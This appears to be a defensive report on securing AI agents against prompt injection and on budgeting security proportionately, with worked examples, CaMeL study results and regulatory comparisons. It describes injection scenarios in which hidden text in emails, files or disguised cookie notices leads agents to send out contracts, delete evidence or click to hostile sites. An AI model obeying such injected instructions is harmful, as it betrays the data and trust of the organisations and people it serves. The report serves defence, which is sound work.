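Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong. In the text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, for example. A provider can use the rule to reject dangerous designs early, but still has to rate the remaining attack scenarios.

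### One unknown injection against two email agents

Suppose a stranger emails the manufacturer about a late delivery and includes a paragraph telling the model to search for contracts, send them to an outside address and delete the email. The paragraph is written in a way that no filter has encountered, and the model obeys completely. The figures below are illustrative.

The first version of the agent uses one account that can search all 40,000 company files and every mailbox, send mail to anyone and permanently delete messages. The agent finds the contracts, sends them and deletes the evidence. The manufacturer may learn of the theft only when a competitor undercuts its prices.

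The other version has narrow rights. Software outside the model checks who sent each email and opens only that customer's folder. If the sender is a stranger, there is no folder to open, and the agent can read only public product sheets. It can send mail only to the customer it is dealing with, and any other message is saved as a draft for an employee. Deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days. Each email is handled in a new session, so text from one can't influence work on the next.

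| Step in the attack | Broad rights | Narrow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Search for contracts | Finds every contract | Finds only public product sheets |
| Send them out | Sends them to the attacker | Leaves a draft for an employee |
| Delete the email | Destroys the evidence | Moves it to a recoverable bin |
| Result | Loss of trade secrets | A few minutes of wasted time |

The injection worked on the model equally well both times. A more capable attacker could take over a real customer's mailbox and obtain the dozen or so files in that customer's folder. If this cost the manufacturer £20,000, compared with £500,000 for the theft of all its contracts, the expected loss would fall by 96 per cent even if the attack were just as likely. With the earlier estimate of a 2 to 20 per cent chance each year, the expected annual loss would fall from £10,000–£100,000 to £400–£4,000.

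This protection makes the agent less convenient for the manufacturer. The agent can't compare terms across customers, employees have to answer new customers themselves, and someone has to keep the list of addresses up to date.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading outside text

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design from Google DeepMind that prevents outside text from determining an agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, which uses separate models for planning and reading.

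Suppose an employee asks an AI service to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the applicants' files. It writes a short program that fetches the files, has a second model summarise them and sends Julie the summary. The second model has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program.

If one file contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger, the planning model never receives that instruction. The reading model may copy it into the summary, but the program has no step that sends email to a stranger, so at worst Julie gets a strange summary.

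A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the employee asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's note, an attacker who can alter the note can change the address without changing the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it allows or refuses the call based on rules the provider has to write, such as a rule against sending private data to someone who may not read it.

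Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the fixed plan without such rules, in systems where several agents divide the work. They ran 949 test cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent.

The remaining attacks worked by passing from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched information about job applicants. A coordinating agent put a summary of it into its instructions to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole text as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which none of the test attacks succeeded.

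That result doesn't prove immunity, because the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, although it had often followed revised injections in *BrowseSafe++*. The better reason for confidence is that the planning model never receives the hostile text. That protection still depends on correct software, and the researchers acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can sometimes fail to track which values depend on untrusted data.

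#### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss in task performance than early descriptions suggested. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the early descriptions, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), says CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in one benchmark with comparable task performance.

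Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan included that possibility. Sometimes one agent returned data for a nearby date, and the next agent used it as if it were for the correct date.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 per cent, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks, far fewer than with the better filter. If there were 40 cases, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than that filter, a difference that could be due to chance. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

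The drawbacks are even greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. They report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

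Foerster and colleagues found that attackers could still steer the agent between steps already in its plan. Many plans included closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice and got the agent to click through to another website. Two additional checks did not reliably stop such tricks. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL and works for a company called AI Sequrity, is an author of both this study and the one by Peters-Gill. He therefore has an interest in the design's success, though both studies report its weaknesses.

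#### Adoption by late 2026

The clearest commercial use of CaMeL's ideas, though a partial one, is in Google's Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks each action Chrome's agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Parker says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, and Google Cloud gives a similar account of Chrome's auto browse feature.

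Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages to decide what to do next, so an injection can influence its plan. Google kept the isolated model but gave up the fixed plan, CaMeL's strongest protection. This makes the browser more flexible, but its security depends more on the checking model's judgement.

### Human approval

Asking a person before an important action can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed. Chrome asks the user before an agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a stored password. It also tries to ask before purchases, payments and messages. A fixed list determines which sites need approval, so a prompt injection can't bypass that check by misleading the model. Chrome is less certain to recognise every other important action.

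Human approval becomes less reliable as people get used to giving it. An employee who checks 60 drafts a day handles about 15,000 in a working year, and perhaps one of them is malicious. After months of harmless drafts, the employee may click "approve" without reading. Meta lists this blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail, but gives no figures for how often it happens.

How well approval works also depends on what the person can see, as the disguised links in GhostApproval showed. For the email agent, ordinary software should therefore display the actual recipient, the full text and the names of any attachments, because a summary written by the model could repeat the attacker's explanation.

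The manufacturer will get more careful decisions if it asks for fewer approvals. Replies to known customers could go out automatically, while messages with new recipients or confidential attachments would need approval. Some developers are reducing such requests much further. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. If users no longer approve each action, the remaining limits have to contain an attack without their help.

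### Noticing an attack and stopping it

An attack can still do some harm when the system has only narrow rights, and how much depends partly on how quickly somebody stops it. The provider needs logs of each prompt, retrieved document, tool call and approval. The ministry notes that a provider's contracts may restrict which logs it can keep and who may read them. Logs of customers' conversations also contain private data that an attacker might steal, so they need their own access limits.

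Service monitoring can detect unknown attacks if it looks for suspicious wording and also for unusual actions, such as the email agent suddenly contacting many new addresses. But a patient attacker can imitate normal work, and harmless activity causes false alarms. If a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and monitoring wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, staff would need more than eight hours a day to check the 100 false alarms at five minutes each.

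Rate limits give staff more time to respond to an attack. If an agent can send *r* messages an hour and staff need *t* hours to stop it, the attacker can send at most *rt* messages. With a limit of 20 an hour, the attacker can send up to 60 messages if staff stop the agent after 3 hours, and up to 1,260 if nobody looks between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. A limit for each user also keeps one visitor from using up the travel company's whole API allowance. But rate limits don't help much when a single message can contain the most valuable design.

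Isolation restricts how far an attack can spread. A provider can run an agent's code in a sandbox that has no access to the internal network or stored passwords. The agent must not be able to change the sandbox's settings. Chrome's design applies the same idea to websites, with one list of sites an agent may read and a second list of sites where it may also click and type. Parker says the first release used only the second list because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks.

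A provider should also be able to switch off one tool without stopping the whole service. If the email agent starts behaving strangely, the manufacturer can block sending while employees keep using it for searches and drafts. Without this option, the person on duty has to choose between letting a possible attack continue and shutting everything down, and may hesitate too long. The switch has to work outside the model, for example by cancelling the credential that the sending tool uses. An instruction in the system prompt to stop sending mail would be useless if the attacker already controls the agent.

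Chrome also gives users some of this control by letting them read a log of the agent's steps while it works and pause or stop the task. Google can then distribute a fix quickly through the browser's automatic updates. A smaller provider should test its own switches before it needs them, including at night and when the engineer who built them is away.

### After an incident

The ministry's guideline recommends keeping logs and regularly reviewing defences, but it doesn't cover replacing credentials, notifying users or reviewing an incident afterwards. A provider therefore has to use other sources to plan these steps, including the experience of companies such as LiteLLM and Hugging Face.

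Once staff have stopped the attack, they should copy the logs before rebuilding any machines. They should then replace every credential the attacker could have reached, even if the logs don't show anyone taking it. This is much quicker if each tool has its own credential, because cancelling one doesn't break the other tools. Credentials that expire after an hour also give an attacker less time to use them.

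The manufacturer also needs to remove the injected text, which may remain in a mailbox, the document store or notes that an agent keeps between sessions. If the manufacturer restores the email agent without finding the message that started the attack, the agent may read the message again and repeat the same actions with its new credentials.

Users need to know what happened to their data and what they should do. If the travel company's chatbot sent fraudulent messages, the company should promptly warn customers not to follow the links, even if it hasn't finished investigating. A later message can correct the details. The provider should also tell the suppliers of the affected model or connector, since their other customers may face the same attack. Deadlines for reporting to regulators vary by country and type of data, so the provider should look them up in advance.

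After an attack, reviewers should trace it step by step and identify what could have interrupted it at each point. Suppose an employee at the manufacturer approved a malicious draft because the screen didn't show its attachments. Adding the injection to a filter would take five minutes and might stop an exact copy. Showing the attachments, or preventing the agent from attaching confidential files, would take longer but would also help against injections that nobody has written yet.

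## What makes a security programme proportionate

Every defence takes money or staff time, or makes the service less useful, so a provider has to decide when to stop adding defences. A security programme is proportionate when the burden and strictness of its measures match the size of the risk. The burden includes what users lose. For example, if a shop made an employee approve every answer its assistant gave about shoe sizes, it would keep customers waiting and prevent hardly any harm.

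A proportionate security programme gives each AI service protection that fits its risks. A company that applies the same 40-point checklist to all its AI services will probably spend too much on a tool that suggests canteen menus and too little on an agent that pays invoices. Legal compliance is also a poor guide, because the strictest AI rules cover only certain uses and may not cover an agent that could empty the company's bank account. The strongest available protection can also be disproportionate. CaMeL made agents much safer but stopped them from completing many ordinary tasks, which would be hard to justify for a chatbot that only quotes the staff handbook.

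Some measures are cheap enough for almost any service. The basic measures for AI systems listed by Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, include audit logs, limits on the number of requests, suitable access rights for developers and checks on outside components. If the risk is low, a provider can reasonably do little more.

### What official texts count as enough

The European Union's AI Act applies its main security requirement to "high-risk" systems. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A system that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's products would not.

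The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their life, with technical defences "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and prompt injection fits that description.

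Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require a similar figure for security. An employer comparing two systems that rank job applicants could therefore find out which is more accurate without learning which is easier to manipulate.

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the Act while it was still a proposal, applies the Act's cybersecurity requirement to the whole AI system, so a provider can't meet it just by renting a robust model. The analysis recommends starting with a security risk assessment. The Act's introductory text, as copied by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also says providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate.

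No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

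Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those so capable that their effects could spread widely across the EU. The Act calls the companies that offer these models providers, but this report calls most of them AI developers. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* applies this whether a company offers the model alone or inside a product. The obligation has applied since 2 August 2025, and according to Cooley, the EU AI Office can enforce it from 2 August 2026. A shop that rents such a model benefits from the developer's protection but still has to secure its own documents and tools.

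The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice has 13 principles, and its "shall" provisions are requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. The Code is more explicit about cost than Article 15. It tells operators to choose controls by weighing several considerations, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". It also warns that some risk will remain after operators apply these controls.

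A weakness of the phrase "corporate risk tolerance" is that a company may tolerate a risk because most of the harm would fall on its customers. The Code partly makes up for this by telling operators to inform users of threats that the developer can't resolve. But a warning is of limited use to someone who can't avoid the service, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer uses it.

The UK government wrote the Code partly as the basis for an international standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025, followed by a European Standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the Code's 13 principles. Companies may follow the standard voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. Following it doesn't automatically prove compliance with the AI Act, because only "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies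 write at the Commission's request, carry that legal benefit.

Japan's technical guideline is also voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) intends it to help each organisation choose reasonable measures for its own circumstances, not to decide who is responsible for a given threat. Following the guideline may still help a company protect its trade secrets legally. To count as a trade secret under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, information must be useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret. The ministry believes that a company that keeps secret data in a properly protected AI system can meet the last condition even if the data later leaks. A manufacturer that lets every employee's chatbot search its designs could have more difficulty meeting it.

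| Text | Main audience | What counts as enough | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Security appropriate to the circumstances and risks | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Binding since 2 August 2025 |
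| UK government's Code | Developers, operators and those who control data | Controls chosen by risk, cost and risk tolerance | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that develop or operate AI systems | Baseline requirements built on the UK Code | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| 総務省's guideline | Developers and providers of systems with language models | Reasonable measures for the organisation's circumstances | Voluntary |

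None of these texts specifies how much a provider should spend. The terms "appropriate" and "adequate" can still apply as attacks and defences change, but a provider may not find out that it has done too little until a regulator or court says so. It should therefore record why it chose each measure and why it rejected stronger ones.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland proposed a way to calculate a sensible security budget in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Suppose a company faces a breach with probability *v* if it spends nothing more on security, and the breach would cost it *L*. Its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the net benefit of the spending is:

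(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. They then study two families of breach functions, which are formulas for how the probability falls as spending rises:

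- *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*
- *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* describe how effective the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

The limit is easy to derive for the lower formula, which can be written as *S* = *v* × e^(−*cz*), with *c* = −*α* ln *v*. At the best level of spending, one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, so *cvL* × e^(−*cz*) = 1 and *z* = ln(*cvL*) / *c*. Dividing this by the expected loss, *vL*, gives ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* = *cvL*. The largest value of this fraction is 1/*e*, reached when *x* = *e*.

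A breach with a 20 per cent probability and a cost of $1 million has an expected loss of $200,000. The ceiling on spending is $200,000 / 2.718, or about $73,600. The company should spend that much only if each $51,000 or so halves the probability of a breach. Spending the full $73,600 would then reduce the probability from 20 to about 7.4 per cent.

If each $20,000 halved the probability, the best budget would be lower, about $55,900, because the company would reach a low risk with less spending. If halving it cost $150,000, the best budget would be zero, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. A company would therefore be wrong to treat 37 per cent as a target.

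#### Objections to the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending depends on the breach functions they chose. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a function that met their general conditions but justified spending up to half of the expected loss. By relaxing the conditions slightly, he found functions that justified spending almost all of it.

Security measures often work only when implemented in full, and the ceiling does not hold for them either. Suppose the company above can rebuild its document search for $150,000, which would reduce the probability of a breach from 20 per cent to almost zero. Half a rebuild would achieve nothing. The full rebuild costs 75 per cent of the expected loss but prevents nearly all of it, so the company gains almost $50,000.

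The probabilities are also guesses. If the probability of a breach is somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, the ceiling is somewhere between about $7,400 and $73,600. The effect of spending is even harder to estimate, because the model doesn't account for attackers who change their methods after seeing what the company bought.

The most serious objection for AI services is that *L* covers only the company's own loss. If the same breach would cost customers another $2 million, the expected loss to everyone is $600,000 and the ceiling rises to about $221,000. A company that ignores its customers' losses will spend too little, even if it does the calculation correctly. The problem is worse for a company close to bankruptcy. If its owners have only $300,000 to lose, counting only their loss lowers the ceiling to about $22,000, although the breach would still cost customers $2 million.

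British safety law gives more weight to the people at risk than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would. An employer generally has to reduce a danger to workers unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under a similar test, a provider would buy a $60,000 defence that prevented $50,000 of expected harm to its customers. This seems a better rule when the people who might be harmed did not choose the risk and do not share in the savings.

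The Gordon-Loeb model is still a useful check on a large purchase. A provider about to spend a sum equal to most of its expected loss on a filter should ask for evidence that the filter has an unusually large effect. It should also check whether it can cheaply reduce the loss from a successful attack (*L*) before spending heavily to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds (*v*). If a payment cap lowers the worst loss from $1 million to $50,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the ceiling to about $3,700. An expensive filter that looked reasonable without the cap may no longer be worth buying.

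### How often to review the defences

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) lets the timing and content of reviews depend on the system's purpose, use and cost, except for reviews after a model changes or learns from new data. It accepts that some systems may need frequent reviews.

Under the UK government's Code, developers and operators should also deal with the risks of any new setting or configuration option, and developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. A provider that rents its model may not control when the model changes, so the Code encourages developers to offer previews and numbered versions, which let a provider test the new model before switching to it.

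Some changes happen outside the company, so a provider also needs regular reviews. A simple calculation shows how purpose and cost can set the interval. Suppose a review costs *c*, and the company holds one every *T* years. New weaknesses appear at a steady rate of *n* a year, and each causes an expected loss of *d* for every year it goes unnoticed. On average, a weakness waits half an interval for the next review. The yearly cost is therefore:

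*c*/*T* + *ndT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*nd*). If a review costs £2,000 and *nd* is £4,000, the company should hold one every year. If *nd* is 36 times as large, at £144,000, because the service can do far more damage, the company should hold a review every two months, which is only six times as often.

Nobody will know *n* and *d* precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. An estimate of *d* that is four times too high only halves the interval. The calculation assumes that a review finds every weakness, which is optimistic. The calculation is most useful for explaining to a finance director why two services need different schedules.

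### Three example programmes

The following programmes are illustrations, and other companies would need different measures and figures. The manufacturer runs an internal chatbot that searches contracts, personnel files and designs. It also wants an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. The shop runs a public assistant that answers questions and shows logged-in customers their own orders, but can't change anything.

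| | Internal document chatbot | Public customer-service bot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of information management | Head of customer service | Finance director |
| Main measures | Searches with the employee's own access rights; shows no outside links or images | Opens only the logged-in customer's orders; limits requests and spending; uses only the shop's own policies | Pays only listed suppliers; matches each invoice to an order; pays up to £1,000 per invoice and £5,000 a day without approval |
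| Testing | Before release and after major changes, from junior employees' accounts and with hostile files | Before release and every three months, with attackers who revise their attempts | Independent red team before release; automatic tests after every change; practice using the off switch |
| Monitoring rhythm | Automatic software alerts; weekly check of attack reports and logs | Daily check of alerts, costs and unusual conversations | Alerts to a person on duty; all payments checked every working day |
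| Full review | Every year | Every three months | Every two months |
| Extra review triggers | New document folder, new model, web or email access | New model, new data source, any ability to change orders | New model or connector, higher limit, new way to add suppliers, any attempted fraud |
| Acceptable remaining risk | An occasional distorted answer; misuse of files the employee could open anyway | Rude answers, a leaked system prompt, a short outage | A loss of up to £5,000 before staff notice |
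| Unacceptable result | A junior employee reads personnel files | One customer sees another's address | The agent pays an account that is not on the list |

Each owner is a manager who can switch the service off and accept its remaining risk. For the payment agent, the finance director has to decide whether the company can afford to lose £5,000.

The internal chatbot has access to valuable documents but has relatively few users, whom the company can trace. The company therefore devotes most of the chatbot's security programme to access rights and little to daily monitoring. A yearly review is enough only as long as the chatbot doesn't change.

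The public bot will face far more attempted attacks, most of them harmless. Its owner should accept that visitors will occasionally get it to say something silly or rude, because preventing every such answer would mean blocking many ordinary questions. A leak of customers' addresses would be unacceptable, so the order database restricts access to them without relying on the model.

An inexpensive limit can make other spending unnecessary, as the payment agent shows. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance each year of taking control of the agent. If the agent could spend the whole £400,000 in the account, the expected loss would be £80,000 a year. The daily limit, combined with a block on automatic payments on days when nobody checks them, reduces the expected loss to £1,000 a year.

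The limit requires employees to approve larger invoices. If there are 2,000 of these a year and each takes five minutes, the work takes about 167 hours and costs about £5,000 at £30 an hour. The limit is worth that cost, but a £10,000 filter to prevent the remaining £1,000 of expected loss would not be worth buying. These figures leave out fraudulent invoices that an employee approves by mistake, but the company already faced that risk before it had an agent.

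One person can monitor attack news for all the manufacturer's services, comparing reports with a shared inventory of components and passing them to the right owner. The schedules in the table differ mainly in how often someone checks the service itself and how fast the company responds.

### A small firm with a high-risk service

Suppose a software firm with five employees sells 20 employers a system that ranks job applicants. A candidate can hide an instruction in a CV to improve their ranking, as David C described. If the attack works, honest applicants lose interviews and may never find out why.

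The AI Act gives such a firm some relief, mainly from paperwork. Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Union will let small and medium-sized companies provide simplified technical documentation on a special form. The effort a company puts into its quality management system, the written procedures that keep its product compliant, should also be proportionate to its size. But the company must still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

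It is sensible to require less paperwork from small firms but the same protection for applicants. A 60-page manual costs a five-person firm a much larger share of its income than it costs a large company, and it may not make any applicant safer. An applicant who loses an interview suffers the same harm whether the firm has 5 employees or 50,000.

The rule can keep small firms out of the market because protection is expensive, leaving applicants with products from a few large companies, which may be no better. But lowering security to help small firms would shift the risk to applicants. The authorities can help by making protection cheaper. The amendments give smaller companies priority access to the EU's planned regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI systems under official supervision. They also require authorities to consider smaller firms' economic viability when setting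 penalties.

Small firms can also get help from their suppliers. Under the Act, a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and assistance it will give the provider. The duty doesn't cover free, open-source tools, except general-purpose models. The five-person firm should ask for these terms before choosing a model, while it can still go elsewhere.

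A small firm can often make its service simpler instead of buying more defences. It could process each CV in a separate session, so that an instruction hidden in one CV can't change another candidate's score. It could read only the text a recruiter would see on the page, which removes white text on a white background. It could also show recruiters the original CV beside the score and have them check a random sample of rejected applicants. None of this requires a security department, though the firm should still pay an outside specialist to attack the system before release.

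Small firms with less risky services can follow much the same order of work. They should remove unnecessary tools and access rights, turn on automatic updates, protect staff logins with a second check, set a spending limit with the model supplier and make sure two people know how to stop the service. They can then spend the rest of their budget testing the most harmful scenario. A firm that still can't protect people adequately should sell a less powerful product.

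The exemption for systems already on the market gives firms a reason to release a system just before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards, so that Article 15 doesn't apply. But a redesign may be the best response to a new class of attack. An employer buying such a system should ask whether it meets the new requirements, regardless of its release date.

### A cheap service that leads to an expensive one

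Suppose a shop pays £50 a month for a small chatbot that tells visitors its opening hours, and would lose perhaps £500 if the chatbot failed. With a 20 per cent chance of a breach, the Gordon-Loeb ceiling on security spending would be about £37, so security would hardly seem worth discussing.

But an engineer has installed the chatbot on the same server as the order system, and both use the same database password. Someone who breaks into the chatbot could copy every customer's records, which might cost the shop and its customers £1 million. The ceiling is now about £73,600, although the chatbot still only gives opening hours.

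The shop should therefore rate a service by the most valuable thing an attacker could reach through it. Departments can easily overlook this when each assesses only its own software. Under the UK government's Code, organisations should include the connections between assets in their inventories and give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used this kind of connection to get from one system to another.

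The shop could protect the chatbot as carefully as the order system, but separating the two would be much cheaper. It might spend £2,000 on moving the chatbot to its own server, giving it no database password and blocking network traffic between the systems. An engineer should then try to reach the order system from the chatbot's server. If the attempt fails, the shop can go back to a security programme sized for a small service. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the network.

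### When no affordable measure is enough

The UK government's Code tells organisations to assess the security risks when they decide whether to build an AI system at all. Developers should also manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. For example, if a service uses only text but its model also accepts images, image input gives attackers another way in without benefiting users. Providers sometimes consider only how to defend such a feature, when they could also remove it.

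A feature is worth keeping if its benefit exceeds the cost of its defences plus the remaining expected loss. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to send refunds to any bank account a customer enters if their payment card has expired. This would save £8,000 a year in staff time. The shop estimates a 50 per cent chance each year that fraudsters would use stolen customer logins to take £60,000 in small refunds, an expected loss of £30,000 a year.

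The best identity check the shop can afford costs £10,000 a year and halves the chance of fraud. The shop would then spend £10,000 and still expect to lose £15,000, to save £8,000. Accepting the risk without the check would be even worse. Insurance might spread the cost over several years, but an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least the expected loss. The shop should leave the feature out.

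The provider doesn't have to remove refunds completely. The assistant can keep paying refunds to the card the customer originally used, and employees can handle the few customers who need another account. This keeps most of the benefit and stops fraudsters from choosing where the money goes. A provider should look for a narrower version like this before giving up a useful feature, and test it as carefully as the original.

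Removing a feature can also move the risk elsewhere. If the manufacturer bans its document chatbot, employees may paste contracts into a public chatbot that the company can't monitor. The manufacturer therefore has to compare its own chatbot with what employees would use instead. An internal chatbot that can't open the most sensitive designs may be safer than none.

A cost-benefit calculation is less suitable when the harm is irreversible and falls on people who have no say in the decision. An assistant that could reveal the home addresses of people hiding from violent relatives might save more money than the provider expects to pay in compensation. The provider should still deny the assistant access to those addresses, and restore the feature that used them only if it can work without them.
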